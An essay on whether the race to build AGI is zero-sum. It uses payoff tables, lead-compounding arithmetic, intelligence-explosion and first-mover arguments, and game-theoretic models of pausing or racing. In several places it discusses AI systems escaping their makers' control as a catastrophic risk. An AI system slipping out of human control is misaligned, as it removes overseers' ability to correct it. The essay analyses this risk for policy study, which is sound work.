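# Is the race to AGI zero-sum? Rivalry, shared safety standards, and the limits of data and hardware

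## What would it mean for the AGI race to be zero-sum?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work of economic or military value at least as well as people. A small number of companies, most of them American, are trying to build it, and the United States government regards the effort as a contest with China. Politicians and executives commonly call this a race, and many add that whoever finishes first will win everything, so no competitor can risk slowing down or accepting common safety rules. That reasoning can be checked with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, which distinguishes contests in which rivals have nothing to agree on from contests in which they do.

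### Who is racing, and for what

The best-known competitors are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. They train their models by adjusting internal numbers, called parameters, on large amounts of data until the models' answers improve. Training and running a model both require computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about ten percent. The Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

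A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and the other between the two superpowers. The American side of the superpower race is easy to document. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the president as proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Washington has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if the government is determined to win.

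It is less clear whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious sign, at least in public, that it is trying to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's main national AI blueprint never mentions AGI and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and Kristy Loke conclude that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. Much of this evidence comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI, and a government trying to win a military race would have reasons to keep quiet about it.

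Some analysts think it is a mistake to treat AI competition as a single race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five contests between the United States and China. The two countries compete to innovate at the frontier, use AI in national security agencies, spread it through the economy, and supply the rest of the world with chips, models and standards. The fifth contest is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both should want to avoid. Each country could plausibly lead in some of these and trail in others. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that AI has no finish line, because rivals copy each advance soon after it appears.

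Someone who believes in a single race could reply that AGI might settle all the other contests at once. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself raised this possibility in the slides *AGI*, where he described present-day AI as many competitions with changing leaders, then asked whether an AGI race would leave "no room for many winners". So it makes sense to start with the version of the contest most favourable to racing, with two rivals, one prize and one winner.

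### Zero-sum and mixed-motive games

In game theory, a game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the result. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose each rival can either race, developing at full speed, or pace, developing only as fast as safety work can keep up. Winning is worth +1 and losing −1. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0. If only one races, it is certain to win. These numbers and those that follow are only illustrative. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff, then Player 2's.

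| | Player 2 paces | Player 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 paces** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Player 1 races** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to race. The game is zero-sum because the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. No outcome can be better for both players than another, because that would raise the total. Each player gets 0 if both race and 0 if both pace, so neither would give up anything by agreeing to pace.

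Another possible result is a catastrophe that ruins both players, such as an AI system that escapes its makers' control or a war that one side starts to stop the other from winning. Suppose ruin has a payoff of −10 for each player and a 5 percent chance of happening whenever anyone races. A lone racer then expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, and the rival who paced expects −0.95 − 0.5 = −1.45. If both race, each expects −0.5.

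| 5% risk of ruin | Player 2 paces | Player 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 paces** | 0, 0 | −1.45, +0.45 |
| **Player 1 races** | +0.45, −1.45 | −0.5, −0.5 |

The totals now differ from cell to cell, and both players prefer pacing together to racing together. This is a mixed-motive game, in which the sides have some interests in conflict and some in common. More exactly, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player also does better by racing whatever the other does. Both would gain if they kept an agreement to pace, but each has a reason to break it.

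Raise the risk to 20 percent and the game changes again.

| 20% risk of ruin | Player 2 paces | Player 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 paces** | 0, 0 | −2.8, −1.2 |
| **Player 1 races** | −1.2, −2.8 | −2, −2 |

If one player paces, the other now does worse by racing than by pacing too, so mutual pacing is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a player who paces while the other races does worse than if both race. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, in which the players must settle on one of two stable outcomes. The size of the shared risk relative to the advantage of being first determines which of the two games the rivals are in.

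Researchers disagree about how large that risk is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Despite this uncertainty, the race is not zero-sum, because any chance of ruin makes racing together worse for both players than pacing together. The same reasoning applies for someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction but takes seriously the chance of a war over AGI.

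Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use tables like these to argue against racing. They begin with the racers' own view, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, arguing that a race raises the odds of accidents, misuse and nuclear war, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because being first may not bring domination. Racing alone then gives the same payoff as mutual restraint, so restraint can hold. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and the dilemma returns if the payoff for racing alone is even slightly above 3.

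*Why AGI is not like climate change*, a 2025 blog post, argues that overfishing and climate change turn from dilemmas into coordination games as the damage mounts and becomes visible, whereas a race to AGI may have only one round and a rival's shortcuts are hard to see. The post allows an exception if racers expect to lose control of what they build, because winning would then bring them no prize. That belief has to be common knowledge, however, since a player who holds it still has to worry about a rival who does not.

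### One winner, and still something to agree on

People in this debate often combine the claims that the winner takes all, that the game is zero-sum, and that cooperation is impossible. For example, the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* traces the idea of an AI race to "winner-takes-all capitalism" and in the same sentence calls the result a zero-sum game.

"Winner takes all" means that the prize is indivisible. This holds in both of the tables with a risk of ruin, since one rival gets everything and the other loses whenever they escape catastrophe. But the rivals still have a common interest in avoiding catastrophe. When both go at the same speed, the contest amounts to a coin toss for the whole prize, and each would rather toss the coin without a one-in-five chance that they both die. Rendall and colleagues make both points, writing that at most one party can win the race and that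 all of humanity could lose it.

The prize may also be divisible. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a race for military supremacy from a race for economic supremacy, which would be more like securing oil, a resource two countries can both have, than building nuclear weapons. Whether the first to build AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, is a factual question that can't be settled with a payoff table.

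A strictly zero-sum game rules out cooperation only when it has two players. With three or more, some can gain by combining against the rest even though the total is fixed, and the AGI race involves several companies and at least two governments. Players may also fail to cooperate in a game that is not zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, both players would gain from restraint but fail to achieve it.

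### Caring only about the rival

A defender of the zero-sum view can object that these payoffs measure the wrong thing, because a great power may care less about its own payoff than about how that payoff compares with its rival's. Scholars of international relations call this motive relative gains. We can model it by scoring each player in the 20 percent table by its own payoff minus the other's.

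| Relative gains only | Player 2 paces | Player 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 paces** | 0, 0 | −1.6, +1.6 |
| **Player 1 races** | +1.6, −1.6 | 0, 0 |

The game is zero-sum again, and racing is again the best choice whatever the rival does. But this result requires strange preferences. In mutual ruin each side loses 10, so the difference is 0, the same score as mutual restraint. A state with these preferences would sacrifice nothing to avoid its own destruction, provided the rival was destroyed too.

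Milder versions are easier to believe. Suppose a state subtracts only a fraction *w* of its rival's payoff from its own. For any *w* below 1, both sides still prefer pacing together, worth 0, to racing together, worth −2(1 − *w*). But racing against a rival who paces is worth −1.2 + 2.8*w*, which is positive once *w* passes about 0.43. So a moderate concern with standing preserves the common interest in pacing but turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, where restraint needs enforcement. How much weight states give to standing probably depends on what they fear. The Lowy Institute describes the choice as between a Second World War-like struggle for existence and a Cold War-like "wrestling match for advantage".

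The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that defeat is at least as bad as ruin. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind. But even officials who think this way would rather win than die. Two such rivals would both be better off if the chance of catastrophe fell and their odds of victory stayed the same, so the game between them is not zero-sum.

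### How talk of a race can start one

In the zero-sum game and the prisoner's dilemma, racing is a player's best choice whatever its rival does. In a coordination game, the best choice depends on what the player expects the rival to do. If Player 1 believes that Player 2 will race with probability *q*, then in the 20 percent table its expected payoff is −2.8*q* from pacing and −1.2(1 − *q*) − 2*q* from racing. The two are equal at *q* = 0.6. Above that, racing is the better choice for Player 1, even if Player 2 does not actually plan to race.

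This adds some precision to an early argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of race rhetoric. Such rhetoric can encourage developers to cut corners on safety, raise the risk of conflict and help bring about the race it describes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call racing a potential self-fulfilling prophecy, since a state that races may convince its opponent that restraint is hopeless. Arbel and Tokson describe the same process as a security dilemma, in which each side's investment looks aggressive to the other and prompts it to invest more. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that a state could attack because it fears a rival is close to a disarming first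 strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

Transformer documents a decade of warnings about a race with China from people with something to gain. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official came to regard this as a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told voters that it would "let China take the lead on AI". These episodes weaken the speakers' credibility more than the claim itself, because a self-interested warning can still be correct.

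There is little evidence that the rhetoric has changed Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, and recalls a Chinese participant at a meeting there saying that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, and Rendall and colleagues, writing more than a year later, still describe a future danger, that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

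## Would the first to build AGI win everything?

The argument for racing to AGI persuades people largely because of what they think the winner would get. Many who want the United States to race believe that a lead of a few months, at the right moment, would give the leader permanent control over everyone else. If instead the runner-up builds similar technology soon afterwards and keeps its independence, there is much less reason to take risks to be first.

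### How a small lead could become domination

The argument starts from the idea that AI systems will eventually do the work of AI researchers. A company could then run many thousands of them at once, and they would improve the next generation of systems faster than people can. Each new generation would speed up research further, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. A developer that entered this process a few months before its rivals would pull away from them. Eventually its systems would be so much better at science, weapons design and hacking that it would have a decisive strategic advantage. It could then stop anyone else from building AGI and make its lead permanent.

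The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that a transition lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project alone in front, while a transition lasting decades would give others time to catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival will be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this passage to capture the case for racing.

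The Lowy Institute has published an even starker version, in which the winner's monopoly lasts practically forever, so each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) instead compares today's AI leaders to the countries that industrialised first and left the rest of the world behind economically.

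The argument also has a commercial version, which needs no intelligence explosion. The company with the best model attracts the most users and revenue. The users' feedback helps to train the next model and the revenue pays for more compute, so the next model is the best one too. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gives some support to the points about both feedback and revenue. It suggests that companies with closed models, which they keep on their own servers, could gain an edge by training directly on users' feedback, and that only real revenue will bring in more investment.

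### What three months are worth

Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader already has what the follower will have in *L* months, so its capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
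| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

A three-month lead makes the leader 19 percent more capable than its rival if capability doubles once a year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. So the argument that the first to build AGI would win everything depends much more on how fast progress becomes than on how far ahead anyone is today.

The six-month column is close to the recent pace. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that improvements in AI software have lately had the same effect as doubling compute about every six months. Eth and Davidson think that automating AI research could make this three to six times faster, which would cut the doubling time to one or two months. The right-hand columns show this conjectured pace.

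According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and measured their time horizon, the length of task they can handle, based on how long it takes a human. Since 2024 the time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months, and open models have trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about twice as long as the best open models could. But GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process ten million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) instead of two million. If open models benefit similarly, a follower could make up for the whole lead by processing five times as many tokens on each task.

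A factor of 8 is also hard to interpret, because a system trained with eight times the compute is not eight times as powerful in a war or a market. It may be easier to understand as a time lag. Three doublings take eighteen months at the recent pace, so if capability doubled every month, a rival three months behind would be like someone today using AI from a year and a half ago. That would be a serious handicap, but it would not obviously leave a large country defenceless.

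The formula assumes that the follower's lag stays the same in months, which may be wrong if followers use AI to speed up their own research and copying. But if the doubling time fell from six months to one, a follower would have to cut its lag from three months to about two weeks just to keep the leader's advantage at a factor of 1.41.

### Can AI accelerate its own development that much?

AI research consists partly of thinking and programming, which AI can do faster, and partly of experiments that occupy a limited number of chips. If experiments that nobody can hurry take up a fraction *s* of the time, even infinitely fast researchers can speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*s*. If those experiments take up half the time, progress can at most double in speed. Shortening a doubling time from six months to one requires *s* to be no more than a sixth. People who expect an intelligence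 explosion can reply that better researchers would lower *s* by choosing better experiments and learning more from small ones, but nobody knows by how much.

More chips would help, but they take a long time to arrive. Sytsma collects estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to get a chip factory running and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. An intelligence explosion over a few months would have to come almost entirely from better software running on existing hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that scaling up compute and data seems to bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. They accept that better algorithms might escape this limit, provided each improvement doesn't make the next one too much harder to find.

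Sytsma built an economic model to see when a lead grows and when it fades. The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and one of its equations describes the technology gap *x* between them:

rate of change of *x* = φ + λ*x* + β*z*

Here φ is a temporary head start, *z* is how much more widely the leader has deployed AI, and β is how much the leader learns from deployment. The key parameter is λ. If it is negative, the follower's copying shrinks the gap. If it is positive, a larger gap grows faster, as in an intelligence explosion. In other equations, deployment depends on technology and hardware, and the richer bloc can invest more in hardware, so the model also includes the commercial loop.

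Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The two blocs converged in about 20 percent of them. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years, and 96 percent of those runs involved self-improving AI.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-improving AI from the outset, and the blocs cannot converge in any of those. Comparing the two kinds of run is more informative. By Sytsma's published counts, roughly 78 percent of the runs with self-improvement reached a hundredfold gap, compared with five or six percent of the runs without it.

 

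The length of the head start mattered much less. When capital moved quickly between investments, extending it from 3 to 24 months raised the share of cases with a hundredfold gap only from 46 to 62 percent.

Even with self-improving AI, the leader took about ten years on average to become a hundred times richer. In the runs that diverged without reaching that threshold, the leader was only about 30 percent richer after twenty years. Sytsma also assumes that the leader's AI works reliably and stays under control, which leaves out one of the main ways a winner could lose what it gained.

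### Copying, theft and the advantages of coming second

A follower can often move faster than a leader because it knows what works. It can skip the leader's failed experiments, hire people who worked on the successful ones and learn from the leader's accidents. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, compares this to the rapid growth of Japan and China in the twentieth century, when they adopted technologies that richer countries had already developed. It also notes that when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, a single published graph made such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

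Followers can also use a leader's model directly. In distillation, a developer pays for access to a better model and trains its own on the answers. A state can also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which means that a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

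A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* has a good reply to all this, which is that leaks, spying and the spread of technology happen at an ordinary human pace. If the leader makes years of progress in months, secrets that take a year to leak out will be worthless when they arrive. The commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough for even a small nation to outgrow the world, and that months might be.

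This reply is weaker against theft of a finished model, since a thief gets all the progress up to that day at once. But if capability doubles every month, a stolen copy that isn't improved will be a factor of 8 behind after three months. To keep up, the thief would have to improve it as fast as the owner improves the original. China has a much smaller share of the world's chips, so it may not have enough compute to do that.

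Copying is also easier when leaders sell access to their models. A company that kept its best model to itself would make it much harder to distil, but would give up the users and revenue that the commercial version of the argument relies on. Forethought expects this to be a problem for governments too. If several American companies had AGI, they would compete to sell its services abroad, and Washington could keep the country's lead only by forbidding sales that made it richer.

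### How long leads last now

The best public evidence on leads compares closed models with open-weight ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models had similar lags when they came out, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

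Other measurements put the lag at between a few months and most of a year. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, puts the average at about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Followers are further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry bases that estimate on a comparison of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model of October 2026, with earlier closed models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for previous open-weight models.

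Some of these gaps have grown a little and others have shrunk, though they should be growing if leads compound in the way the commercial argument predicts. The followers haven't caught up either. Interconnects describes open models as in perpetual catch-up, because the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks. It also counts four substantial providers of closed models, so no single company alone has whatever advantage revenue and users bring.

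The order among the leaders also changes quickly. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and Kimi 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all with 53. By the time of Raschka's comparison six weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 was in the lead.

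But the gaps between public models may understate the leads that matter because, as Raschka warns, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected users, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities had arrived by late September. The lag was about five months from the announcement, and longer from the day Mythos Preview first worked.

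Public tests may understate how far followers lag, because followers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Followers have unreleased models too, so in some cases the true gap could be smaller than it looks. But a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would have strong reasons to keep the best version for its own research, and public comparisons would then be a poor measure of its lead.

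### What a country that came second could still do

Even a large lead in AI is decisive only if it gives a country power over others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think many advocates of racing imagine a threshold level of AI that gives its owner control over anyone one level below. They find it more plausible that domination requires a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. A country at level 29 facing a rival at level 30 would have its own AI to defend its networks, design weapons and run its economy.

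Adoption takes time as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and factories and robots improve more slowly than software. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "Not much" as a possible consequence of AGI if there are serious bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and real-world effects are slow to appear.

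A country that lost the race might still have nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its weapons. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other means of delivery. If Fearon is right, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. That would greatly reduce the first-mover advantage, since the runner-up would keep its territory and its government.

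The Lowy Institute article disagrees, arguing that the winner's monopoly on AGI would end the deterrent effect of mutually assured destruction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about this, because AI might find hidden submarines and missile launchers. But to dominate, the leader would need to find nearly all of them and be sure that it had.

A country that was falling behind could also sabotage the leader's training runs, or hack or bomb its data centres, before the leader finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using such threats for deterrence, in a regime they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the regime could last, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. While it lasted, it would make a decisive lead harder to achieve but raise the risk of war for both sides.

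Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most interesting objection is that the winner may not control its own AI. Without that control, a company or state would not have a decisive strategic advantage. An intelligence explosion is the process most likely to produce a huge lead, but it also leaves the least time to check whether the systems do what their makers want. They conclude that winning is less likely to bring domination than advocates of racing believe, but concede that none of their points is conclusive.

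### Domination without an attack

Forethought's essay offers the best reply, because it avoids most of these obstacles. A country might come to dominate just by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone. Today, large and small economies can grow at the same rate, so their relative sizes stay the same. After AGI, a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise with its size. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

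*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start and *k* is a constant. Take two economies of size 10 and 8, with *k* = 0.01 and time in years. The larger one begins with a lead of 25 percent. After five years it is 1.5 times as large as the other, and after nine years 3.5 times. In year ten the equation runs to infinity, which no real economy could do, but the gap could become very large before physical limits slowed the leader down.

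Other countries could prevent this, according to the essay, because countries trade and the United States has only about a quarter of the world economy. The rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to win alone. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share, noting that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

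Copying is a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable if it helped, for example, German companies make robots, which would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on chip exports.

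This is a real route to domination, but the first country to build AGI would not dominate automatically. It would have to hold a coalition together and turn down profitable trade, while its rivals had time to respond. How much their response would achieve again depends on whether AI can improve itself. Sytsma simulated strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, starting when its income was already five times the follower's. The restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of those with it.

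### The American nuclear monopoly

Few countries have had a potentially decisive weapon to themselves. The clearest example is the United States, which tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, just over four years before the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That lead was much longer than any measured gap in AI.

The United States' monopoly on the atomic bomb did not allow it to dominate the world. In 1946 it proposed placing atomic energy under international control and eventually giving up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, because the terms would have kept it from building its own. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war while only the United States had the bomb, but President Truman's government never adopted that policy.

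One reason was that the lead was less useful than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and fifty in the middle of 1948, too few for it to be confident of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could also have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. Copying also shortened the monopoly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. It came sooner than the Americans expected. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

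Unlike AGI, an atomic bomb does not help much in designing the next one or in making an economy grow, so the episode is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. It is better evidence about what happens after one country takes the lead. A government with a four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world couldn't easily use it to control its main rival, and chose not to go to war to try.

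## When does racing become the rational choice for a nation?

A government may think that building AGI first is worth some danger even if it doubts that the winner would dominate the world. Whether it should race then depends on what it would gain by winning, how much rushing would improve its chances, and how much damage rushing could do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) combines these quantities in a simple model of two countries.

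### The price of being first

Each country chooses between a baseline programme and an accelerated one, which goes faster by giving up some risk mitigation. Neither knows what the other has chosen. Exactly one builds AGI first and gets *A*. The other gets *B*, the gain from adopting AGI that its rival developed. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from disasters such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

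Suppose the rival stays at the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second. But it also brings the cost *c* on itself. So it gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If one country has accelerated, both will bear *c* whether or not the other follows. Staying at the baseline would only cut the second country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to *x*, so it does better to accelerate too, however large *c* is.

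Nobody has measured these quantities for AGI, but an example shows how they interact. If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the left side of the inequality is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If *c* is 10, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first in each cell.

| *c* = 10 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

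This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries do better if both hold back (60 each) than if both accelerate (50 each), but each can get 66 by accelerating alone and would get only 34 if it held back while the other accelerated. If *c* rises to 25, it is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

| *c* = 25 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
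| **Country 1: accelerated** | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

Accelerating alone now brings 51 instead of 60, so neither country would want to break an agreement to hold back. This is a coordination game, and the remaining obstacle is each country's suspicion that the other will accelerate. A country should stay at the baseline only if it thinks the chance of that is less than 1 − 16/*c*. This threshold is 36 percent when *c* is 25 and 84 percent when *c* is 100. A greater shared danger makes restraint sensible even for suspicious governments, but never for one that is certain its rival is racing.

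The game can also change while the danger stays the same. If the second country got 60 instead of 20, the threshold would fall from 16 to 8, and restraint would be stable even at *c* = 10. Raising *x* from 0.3 to 0.4 would have the same effect, because cutting safety would then improve a country's odds by less.

The conclusion that a country should always race against a racing rival depends on a questionable assumption about *c*. In the model, one accelerated programme imposes all of *c* on both countries, even if the careful country finishes first, and a second adds nothing. If instead a catastrophe can come only from the winner's system, a careful country has a 30 percent chance of preventing it by winning. With the other numbers unchanged, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone once *c* passes about 23, and above about 53 it should hold back even if its rival races.

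Which version is better depends on whether a government fears a war over AGI or losing control of AI. Whose system gets built matters a great deal for the risk of losing control, but a war could start before anyone finishes building one.

### When one country is ahead

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical, although the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead model a frontrunner and a laggard in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where each can race to superintelligence or pause. They assume that a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that a winner that paused has none. They base the 15 percent loosely on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

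Suppose the winner takes everything, luck plays little part, and the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both sides raced or both paused. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then give the laggard a 38 percent chance of winning if it races while the frontrunner pauses, up from 12 percent if it pauses too. The laggard will pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad for it as a safe victory would be good. The frontrunner prefers to pause, even while the laggard races, once a catastrophe would be about 1.4 times as bad for it as a victory would be good.

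Between those two values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. This is a problem for the argument that the United States must race because it is ahead. A country with a large lead gains little by cutting safety, since it would probably win anyway. The same calculation suggests that an agreement has to satisfy the country that is behind.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally capable countries both race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of the prize. Above about 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each wants to do what the other does. These thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the parameter they call technological uncertainty doubles. This parameter measures how much the result depends on luck, and the more it does, the less a country can improve its chances by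 rushing. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but someone always wins in their equations.

### When the rivals disagree about the danger

Both of these models give the two countries the same estimate of the risk. In reality, their estimates may differ, and one sceptical government is then enough to start a race that the other thinks is a mistake. Suppose one government puts *c* at 25 and the other at 10. The less worried one will accelerate whatever its rival does. If the more worried one knows this, it has to choose between a payoff of 19 for holding back and 35 for racing, so it races too.

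This weakens the more hopeful part of Roussel and colleagues' argument. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more attractive. But an agreement requires both governments to be worried enough, and each to know that the other is. Much of their evidence is also from 2023 and 2024, before Washington made winning the race its official policy.

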